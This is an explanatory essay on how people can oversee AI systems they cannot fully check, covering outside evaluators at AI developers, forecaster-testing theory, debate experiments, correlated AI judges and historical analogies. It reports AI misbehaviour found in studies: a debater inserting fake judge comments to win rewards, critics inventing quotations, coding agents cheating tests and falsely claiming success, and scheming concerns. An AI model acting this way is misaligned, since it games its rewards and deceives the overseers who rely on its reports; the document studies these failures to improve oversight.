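| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
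| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly work against the company | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks, studying the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

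These groups have the expertise that most auditors lack. METR could use its access at Anthropic to find something like the missing survey answer before a report came out. But a government mostly learns what the evaluators publish. The companies also choose the evaluators and may come to depend on them for good publicity. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may start to side with them, as some commissars did with the officers they oversaw.

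Evaluators' funding is a further problem. Anthropic directly pays for the work of Faculty, which belongs to Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. Anthropic has discussed letting nonprofits cover their own costs, which avoids the conflict of interest but limits how much they can do.

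In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's promise to give evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Zvi welcomes the November agreements but says they fall well short of that promise. They are brief, they restrict whom the evaluators can talk to, and none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

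Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, their former colleagues have reason to be careful. Evaluators need those colleagues to tell them what is missing from the files, as the FAA needed Boeing's engineers to mention the simulator test.

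### Could anyone else run the tests?

Developers have a good argument that much of this work has to be done inside the company. Only they hold the unreleased models and the training records, and few others could afford the computing power. Shortly before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 processors, at more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of data for incidents. Even Anthropic's staff read very little of what its agents do. Its automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

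This is a reason to use the developer's machines, but not to let the developer choose the questions or write the report. An outside evaluator can design a test, have the company run it and examine the raw results. OpenAI has already worked with METR to test how well its monitoring holds up. Anthropic has given deep access to METR staff working at the company, which shows that a developer can do this if it wants to.

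The companies also worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, although Anthropic's position had apparently softened by the 8th. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but METR has agreements with both companies, and few groups could take its place.

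## Debate between two AI systems before a non-expert judge

Few organisations can evaluate a frontier AI model, and most of them need its developer's permission to do so. A second AI system is easier to obtain than a qualified evaluator. In debate, two systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them, much as a jury decides between two lawyers. Debate is meant to let the judge pick the right answer even when the judge could not work it out alone.

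Economists have studied a simpler case, weather forecasting, in which two specialists are easier to judge than one. Each forecaster gives a daily probability of rain, and the overseer judges them using only the forecasts and the weather.

### How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

The best-known test is calibration. It should have rained on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster said 70%. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test, however the weather turns out, by choosing his forecasts partly at random (Pomatto, *Testable forecasts*, 2021).

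A simpler test compares the average forecast with the share of days on which it rained (Olszewski and Sandroni 2008, *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*). A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass it. He says 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever his past forecasts add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than 0.5, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true share. His forecasts still don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

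Other tests look harder but have the same weakness. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days. Suppose the tester passes a forecaster who gave the sequence that occurs a higher probability than a benchmark of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, call it impossible, and give each of the others 1/1,023. He has a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing, because he fails only if the sequence he ruled out occurs. Pomatto gives a general version of this trick.

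Sandroni proved in 2003 that well-designed tests can have the same problem. As Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) restate the result in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, an ignorant forecaster can make himself likely to pass any test that anyone who knows the true probabilities is likely to pass. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests with no time limit, provided the forecaster announces one forecast at a time.

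The tester has some defenses against an ignorant forecaster. She can demand a complete theory in advance, including what the forecaster would predict after weather that never happens. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) shows that there is a test an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing, but earlier results imply that it cannot guarantee a verdict by a fixed date. She can also use what she already knows about the subject. Eclipses do not happen by chance, so she can fail anyone who does not predict them with near certainty. That is why Goldman's eclipse forecaster can prove his expertise with a track record. The same rule applied to rain would fail an expert who honestly forecasts a 60% chance.

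These results cover the worst case. The ignorant forecaster has to know the test in advance, and many real ignorant forecasters would not be clever enough to exploit it. But an AI system trained against a fixed test has many chances to find out what passes.

### Comparing two forecasters

The problem largely disappears if the tester has two forecasters and one of them knows the true probabilities. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proved that the tester can then identify the informed forecaster with a simple comparison of their records.

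Suppose one forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 80% each day and the other always says 50%. If it rains on eight days out of ten, the informed forecaster gave that sequence a probability about seven times as high as the other did:

(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) ÷ 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.9

After 30 days at the same rate, the factor is over 300. However the ignorant forecaster chooses his forecasts, the chance that he ever gets ahead of the informed one by a factor of k is at most 1/k, so he has at most a 1% chance of ever getting ahead by a factor of 100. He can keep level by copying the informed forecaster's forecasts, in which case the tester has two good forecasts.

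A second forecaster matters because he shows what the first one could have known. If a season is equally likely to be wet or dry, someone who does not know which it is can honestly forecast a 50% chance of rain on the first day, and a test that accepts every honest forecast has to accept his. His forecast looks poor only beside that of someone who knows the season is wet. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test requires no prior knowledge of the weather and reaches a verdict in a fixed time.

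However, an overseer may not know whether either specialist is informed. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) study a test that checks each forecaster on days grouped by what the others said. For example, the test measures how often it rains on days when one forecaster says 50% and another says 80%. A true expert is guaranteed to pass whatever the others do, and false experts fail except in a mathematically small set of cases.

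All these tests compare a prediction with what later happens, as when a forecast is checked against the weather. A new proof or a piece of career advice may have no such outcome to check, so debate relies on a judge's verdict instead.

### Questions that a judge can settle by hearing both sides

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the scheme in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which one said the most useful true things, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The scheme depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

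One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge cannot count them, so she asks Alice to split the total between the numbers up to 500 and the rest. The true figures are 95 and 73, so Alice has to give a false figure for at least one half. Bob points out a false figure, Alice splits that half again, and after about ten splits they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. For a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 splits.

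Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to describe which questions a judge could settle through debate. On her own, she can answer only questions she can work out quickly. If one system gives her an answer and supporting evidence, she can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, the class called NP. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, she can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it took. One such problem is finding the best move in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. A beginner who cannot evaluate a champion's move can watch two champions play on from it and count the score.

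"AI Safety via Debate" calls its comparison with complexity theory an analogy, since people are not algorithms and AI systems do not play perfectly. In the paper's only experiment, the judge was an image classifier rather than a human. Two programs argued about which digit a picture showed by revealing a few of its pixels to the classifier. With six pixels, competition between the programs raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

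### When the honest side cannot find the mistake

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong. For a billion numbers, that could mean counting the primes himself. If he is certain that her total is false but cannot tell where the error is, he has to guess at each of the 30 splits, and one wrong guess takes him to a stretch that Alice counted correctly. His chance of reaching the error is about one in a billion, so the judge will almost always side with Alice.

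A dishonest debater can exploit this by making a long argument with a flaw that neither the judge nor the opponent can find. OpenAI's 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof was long enough to contain such a flaw.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the 2018 scheme assumed an honest debater who could carry out an exponential amount of computation. It presents versions in which the honest side can always win with a manageable amount, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a further version from 2025, meant to deal with arguments that persuade a judge but are hard for her to evaluate. These results are theorems about idealised debaters and do not establish whether a person will recognise a flaw when the honest side points to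 it.

### From hidden texts to unfamiliar topics

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one assigned answer before the same judge. Experiments from 2022 to 2024 gave mixed results. One or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. Debate did better when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not, first with human debaters in 2023 and then with AI systems in 2024. In other experiments in 2024, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence, which would mean that debate had mostly helped by giving judges information they lacked.

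In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people who lacked knowledge of the subject. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing, and wrote ten pairs of claims on each, with one true and one false claim in every pair. In a pair about supersonic airliners, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that this held back an existing market. The false claim was that the government paid for exploratory research and then gave up because supersonic flight was not viable.

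Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. The researchers recruited native English speakers online as judges and told them not to look anything up. Each judge chose a claim and gave a confidence score, read one debate, and then chose again. In consultancy, the same model argued for one claim, and the judge could ask it questions. The researchers kept 507 of about 690 participants across five experiments.

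Here are the results for the two main comparisons, with the percentages converted into numbers of people:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Mean confidence | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |

More people changed their minds under consultancy than under debate, but about as many moved away from the truth as towards it. That would happen if many of them simply followed the consultant, which had to defend the false claim in some sessions. Judges in consultancy also gained more confidence than those who read debates, so an overseer who relied on judges' confidence would have preferred consultancy.

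### How much the human result shows

The result for debate depends on 23 people who changed their minds, 19 in one direction and 4 in the other. If each had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. Carro and colleagues put the probability at 0.028 after correcting for the many other comparisons in the study. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

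Accuracy also started unusually low. The researchers first asked each person about the general topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a working supersonic aircraft, and aimed for an even split between those who were right and those who were wrong. They wrote the false claims to fit the wrong general belief. Of the 45 people in the debate group who held the wrong general belief, only nine began with the right claim, and 20 ended with it. Among the other 47, the number who were right rose from 29 to 33. Most of the gain therefore came from people whom the design had made likely to start out wrong. If four-fifths of people had held the right general belief, the same changes within each group would have raised accuracy by about 12 points instead of 16.

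The judges' final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two claims, since the margin of error is about ten points each way. The judges began below 50%, so reading anything that made them forget their first opinion and guess would have raised their accuracy, but forgetting does not explain the pattern well. If the 38 people who were right at first had then guessed, about 19 would have switched to the wrong claim, and only four did.

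The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks from the two headline figures. The groups began ten points apart, and they were so small that luck could easily explain the gap between their final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic, and 58.4% were right. Carro and colleagues treat this as a hint that the correction carried over, although they could not distinguish it statistically from guessing.

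The researchers also tested group decisions by sorting existing judges into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards. Simple majority voting gave 43.1% and 62.5%. After the debate, the two methods differed by only two groups (47 correct against 45), which is little evidence that either is better. The gain of nearly 20 points under both methods measures the effect of the debate on groups, not the benefit of voting, because the researchers counted group votes both before and after the debate.

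Talking for a few minutes after the debate did not make groups of judges more accurate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by five points. Confidence was more useful when judges reported it straight after the debate. Keeping only the judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but meant discarding nearly three-quarters of the judgements.

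The choice of claims limits what the study can show about an expertise gap. The researchers wrote the claims without having specialists verify them, and most people could settle the one about supersonic flights by searching for a few minutes. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because they were unfamiliar, not because they needed long chains of reasoning. A judge assessing a medical argument or a proof cannot look up the answer so easily.

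### AI systems as judges

Since people are slow and expensive, developers would like weaker AI models to judge most debates. Carro and colleagues tried eight, and the results varied:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models probably knew the facts from training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be persuaded to abandon correct answers. The human judges had much more room to improve. The study therefore does not show that people are better judges of debates than AI models. Even after its debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people.

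To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed some models to hold the false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then corrected itself quite often, while GPT-5.2 became more wrong. Carro and colleagues concede that a model told to believe something may also stick to it because it is following instructions.

AI judges on a panel sometimes deferred to one another, much as followers defer to Goldman's guru. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority often gave way to the other two, and did so more often when its general belief was the right one. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. Deliberation improved accuracy only on panels of different models, and the gain was clear only with seven members (from 58.3% to 64.3%). The judges on those panels also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas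 helped.

### A critic who is free to agree

An opponent with an assigned side objects whether the answer is right or wrong, so the judge has to rely on the content of the objection. Elasky and colleagues instead had a stronger model propose an answer and let a critic agree or disagree with it. If the critic objects to wrong answers more often than to right ones, the fact that it objects is evidence that the answer is wrong, like an independent dentist's second opinion.

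The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with answers a computer could mark. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic, so it never had to argue for an answer it thought was false. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong answers equally, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

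| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (unclear) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (unclear) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

With simpler instructions, the gain in the first row was only 7.3 points.

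Where debate helped, it reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly affected how often the judge rejected correct answers. A cut of that size matters when the verdicts are used as rewards. In the earlier example of a specialist who is right half the time, lowering the false positive rate from 40% to 30% would raise the share of approved answers that are correct from 69% to 75%.

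In the two pairs without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objection instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a critic who knows more than the judge and a judge who verifies what the critic says. But both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

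One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This is convenient because a single critique takes few resources, but it also means that the experiment did not test the central idea of the 2018 proposal, in which the debaters narrow a large dispute step by step to something the judge can check.

### Training the debaters to win

None of these experiments trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and such training rewards each debater for arguments that persuade the judge, even misleading ones. Wen and colleagues found that a model misled human raters more easily after it had trained on the approval of similar people.

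In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. They used a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash and a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the baseline, one player wrote a solution and earned a reward for convincing the judge. In debate, a second player, the same model with different instructions, wrote a critique before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, it earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

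Without a critic, the model soon learned to cheat by inserting comments into its solutions as though the judge had written them. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's own reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while rewards kept rising.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as they had been, and accuracy did not collapse. Its peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model that trained on the right answers. Debate thus closed a little under half of the gap:

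(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The peak is only two points higher, but staying at that peak is more valuable than the gain. A developer without an answer key would not know when the baseline had started to decline, and so would not know when to stop.

### Critics who exploit the judge

The result depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training probably teaches the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a limit also keeps an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

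Even with limits, the critic did not become honest. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did so. By the end it rarely did, because objecting earned more reward, and it learned to quibble about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing most of its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply helped that judge considerably, although the solver used capital letters and made accusations.

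In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved slowly, although it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when asked to classify them directly. This casts some doubt on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, since a critic that could recognise the truth still had trouble getting the judge to accept it. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic, for the critic to learn from them.

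Persuasiveness and accuracy can improve together. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved debating instructions over 20 generations, keeping those that won most often before an AI judge that could not see the text under discussion. In one run, the instructions that won more debates also led the judge to the right answer more often. But in a run with 100 questions, instructions based on deception overtook those based on reason in the last two generations. Until then, the winning instructions may have helped the judge because good arguments were the easiest way to win.

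In mathematics, an honest critic can also point to a specific error. On a question of judgement, such as whether a summary is fair, the judge may find it harder to tell a weak objection from a sound one. Both players in the DeepMind experiment were copies of one model, so they may share blind spots, and if both miss an error, neither can point it out to the judge. The two Soviet groups working on the hydrogen bomb had less in common, since only one had seen the American design.

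Nobody in these 2026 experiments trained debaters against human judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, about 58% of participants chose the right claim after reading arguments from a model without this training. Training a debater on thousands of human verdicts could teach it to explain the truth more clearly, or to exploit a human weakness similar to the AI judge's weakness for long critiques. A developer could tell which had happened by testing the judges during training on questions with known answers, as the DeepMind team did, but only in subjects where such questions exist.

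## How far the human cases carry over to AI

Many overseers in the ten cases so far had nothing like the DeepMind team's answer key. The table below has two rows for Soviet scientists because the same leaders oversaw physics much better than biology.

| Case | What the overseer could not judge | What earned rewards | Independent channel | When the truth showed | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
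| Chinese grain reports | Harvests he did not see | Record yields | None that Mao used before late 1960 | After about two years | Harvests nearly doubled on paper |
| Red Army officers | Whether an order was sound | Looking loyal | Secret police | Quickly in battle, sometimes never for loyalty | Possibly over-cautious orders; invented plots |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Nuclear physics | A working bomb | Spies, then the explosion | After four years | Little in the reports |
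| Lysenko's biology | Genetics and crop trials | Quick promises | Rival biologists, later silenced | In trials by the mid-1930s, officially in 1965 | False results |
| Vietnam War | Which facts meant progress | Body counts | An opinion survey from 1970 | Partly in 1968, more fully after the war | Inflated counts |
| Chatbots | Answers too long to check in minutes | Raters' approval | Answer keys, in experiments | Within days for flattery | More convincing mistakes |
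| Coding agents | Work the user did not read or run | Probably looking finished | The transcript and the program | When someone looks | Overstated reports |
| Tests of frontier models | Whether a score reflected ability | High scores | Outside audits | After months or years | Cheating; right answers marked wrong |
| AI-written research | Proofs and experiments | Apparent successes | Lean and rival specialists | From a day later to not yet | Some claims wider than the proofs |
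| Governments and AI developers | What happened inside the company | Reassuring reports | Server logs | After 12 weeks for the Medicare breach | Late disclosure |
| Debate | The disputed question | The judge's vote | The opposing debater | At once, because researchers had the answers | Quibbles and invented quotations |

In most of these cases, the work or the reports drifted towards whatever the overseer rewarded. They drifted little with the bomb, where the reward depended on a result that Beria could see and the physicists could not fake. But a quick check only helps if someone does it, and some users of coding agents never run the program. Overseers could often have had better information, too. China's statisticians had some accurate harvest figures, and OpenAI's testers had noticed that something was off, but their superiors did not ask or overruled them.

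The case of the secret police suggests that independent information is not enough, because they gained by reporting plots that did not exist. But incentives do not explain everything. Faulty answer keys lowered models' scores, which no developer wanted, and the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote bad papers but reported them candidly.

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong. They can suggest how oversight fails, but not how often.

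### Can people buy expertise they lack?

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that people who lack expertise cannot reliably buy it. He is criticising plans to hand AI most of alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink, and the expert fails to make her understand why he cannot draw them.

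Wentworth thinks real clients may be worse off because they first have to find an expert. A client who cannot tell good work from bad may hire someone confident but incompetent, or an expert who is willing to hide problems. Trial and error won't help, because the client won't know that anything has failed. Training a model on non-experts' approval has the same weakness. Wentworth mainly recommends that clients learn the subject, and he expects even partial knowledge to help.

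Commenters objected that this argument would also rule out arrangements that work. Managers employ people whose work they could not do, and no single person could design a whole iPhone. They added that anyone can recognise some results, such as astronauts landing on the Moon. He answered that when outsourcing succeeds, the client could usually have done each piece himself or is buying something standardised. His uncle, who had ordered an app for his septic business, could see that it was slow and buggy but could not tell which programmers were competent.

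The Soviet bomb project mostly supports the commenters. So does the Russian Civil War, which the Bolsheviks won using officers whose profession they had not learned themselves. But Beria needed a physicist to interpret his spies' reports, and the bomb he got was a copy of an American one, even though his own physicists could design a better one.

Ignorance only partly explains Stalin's support for Lysenko, who looks like the charlatan in Wentworth's argument. A trained chemist had told Stalin that Lysenko was wrong, but Stalin liked the theory. China's leaders could already tell a good harvest from a bad one, so learning agronomy would have done little for them. They needed to want to know how the harvests were going, and to go and look for themselves.

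### Is checking easier than doing?

A reviewer of Wentworth's essay objects that it neglects the main reason people hope outsourcing alignment research to AI will work, which is that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argues, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone who hadn't. The reviewer still thinks outsourcing could work only for very cautious developers, with safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

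Checking a proof with Lean can be much easier than writing one, but an expert still has to confirm that Lean checked the right theorem. For an experiment, checking the work is much closer in difficulty to doing it. The specialists who rejected the AI-written papers relied on what they had learned from doing similar research.

How hard it is to find a mistake also depends on how the work came about. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose that 100 AI-written papers contain 20 obvious mistakes, which reviewers catch 95% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which they catch 20% of the time. Training then removes nine-tenths of the obvious mistakes:

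| | Mistakes | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 23 | 17 |
| After training | 22 | 6 | 16 |

Reviewers now find about a quarter as many mistakes as before, so the papers seem far better, but the reviewers still miss almost as many. The outcome was worse in Wen and colleagues' experiment because the wrong answers became more convincing.

Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might do something a human researcher is unlikely to do, such as saving a test for hidden motives as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

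### Fear, ambition and training

A Chinese official who reported a shortage in 1959 risked his career, and a Tsarist officer who defected put his family in danger. AI systems have no career or family to put at risk. Coding agents often report that work is unfinished as soon as the user asks, while few officials in Henan would have admitted a shortage that readily.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer who can let a person or an AI system make a decision. The person needs a motive to study the options, while the AI system has the further advantage that its choices are closer to what the employer wants. An employer who wants the person to keep making an effort may even invest less in making the AI reliable. But the model assumes that the AI is better aligned, and a real overseer has to find out whether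 it is.

People who distort reports out of fear or ambition must first work out what their superiors want, but training can distort an AI model's reports without that step. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares AI with Volkswagen, whose engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran. An AI model can adapt to a test without anyone planning it. The article goes too far in treating benchmarks in general as direct inputs to a model's reward, because a developer can keep a test out of training, but its point holds for the tasks that supply the reward.

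Models can also misbehave when nothing threatens them. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. AI systems are probably easier to question because they have no fear, but their first reports can still be dishonest.

### Records and reruns

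Fan and colleagues had to infer what Chinese officials had known from grain shipments made half a century earlier. Someone overseeing an AI agent can often read a complete log of what it did. Historians also can't rerun 1958 to see what would have happened under a leader who welcomed bad news, but an overseer can run an agent again with one thing changed, as researchers did when they told DeepSeek v4 Pro that the check on its work was back on.

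Being able to rerun a model is probably the greatest advantage that people overseeing AI have over people overseeing humans, but it is mainly available to whoever controls the model. The Australian government, for example, could not replay the agent that entered its Medicare portal. Reruns are also less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested.

### Second opinions from similar models

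An overseer can ask ten AI judges for a second opinion almost as easily as one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much the extra judges add. They gave pairs of answers to ten judges, built from five small open models with two sets of instructions each, and recorded which judges picked the wrong answer. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then n judges provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

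n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation between the judges was 0.206, so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation can make weak evidence look strong. In up to 28% of comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference between two systems, but a test that accounted for the correlation did not.

Stronger judges' errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they were wrong on the same questions 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If two judges are each wrong on 8 questions in 100, they would both be wrong on 0.64 questions in 100 by chance. Multiplying by 7.7 gives about 5, so the second judge is also wrong on more than half of the questions the first gets wrong. By the formula, the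 three judges together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones.

Some of this overlap may come from wrong labels in the answer key. When a label is wrong, good judges will all disagree with it and seem to share an error. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the figure for the ten weaker judges. But wrong labels matter more for judges that make few errors of their own.

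Other studies, however, have found similar overlaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge, though it cannot establish whether the cause is shared training, unclear instructions or disagreement among the human raters.

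An AI judge's own errors matter most when it judges a stronger model. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, and cannot credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself and underrates stronger ones.

Mixing strong and weak judges helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90%, but the three models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. On harder safety questions, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%.

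People share errors too, as China's provincial leaders did, and none of these studies shows that AI judges share more errors than human specialists do. But an overseer with some trusted answers can easily measure how often AI judges make the same errors, which Mao could not do with his provincial leaders.

### More evidence than people can weigh

AI systems can produce research faster than people can read it, so reviewers will be under pressure to hurry. Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how to combine so many results. They imagine ten AI-written papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden aim. Each paper could be sound on its own terms, but all ten could depend on the same unproven assumption.

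Suppose that scheming and not scheming are equally likely at first, and that each paper comes out favourable for certain if the model is safe, but only half the time if it is scheming. Ten independent favourable papers would put the odds at 1,024 to 1 that the model is safe. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers would come out favourable whatever the model was like. The odds fall to about 10 to 1:

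1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 9.9

Another hundred papers with the same assumption would hardly change this. Someone who read three of the ten papers and noticed the assumption would be better informed than someone who only counted them.

AI's speed also helps the overseer, who can run more tests in a week than an army could hold inspections in a year, though someone would still have to read the results of most of those tests.

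### What principal–agent theory leaves out

Economists call the overseer a principal and the specialist an agent, and have written extensively about how agents exploit what their principals cannot see. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that anyone who expects AI to differ radically from these cases should have to show why. For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched the literature and consulted specialists, and concluded that existing models have little to offer on AI risk.

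They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. In the models, the agent usually knows more than the principal, but the principal knows every action the agent could take. This rules out the case many AI researchers fear, in which a system does something harmful that nobody had thought of. The models also typically assume that someone can enforce the contract. Small changes in their set-up can reverse their conclusions.

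Hanson objected that critics can say this about any theory, and that real agents surprise their principals all the time. He is right that a simple model can still be useful. Holmström and Milgrom's account of neglected tasks fits a coding agent that writes code to pass the tests about as well as it fits a battalion commander. But Prendergast's model of yes-men could not explain the contest between Chinese provinces, so even for human agents it is risky to rely on one model.

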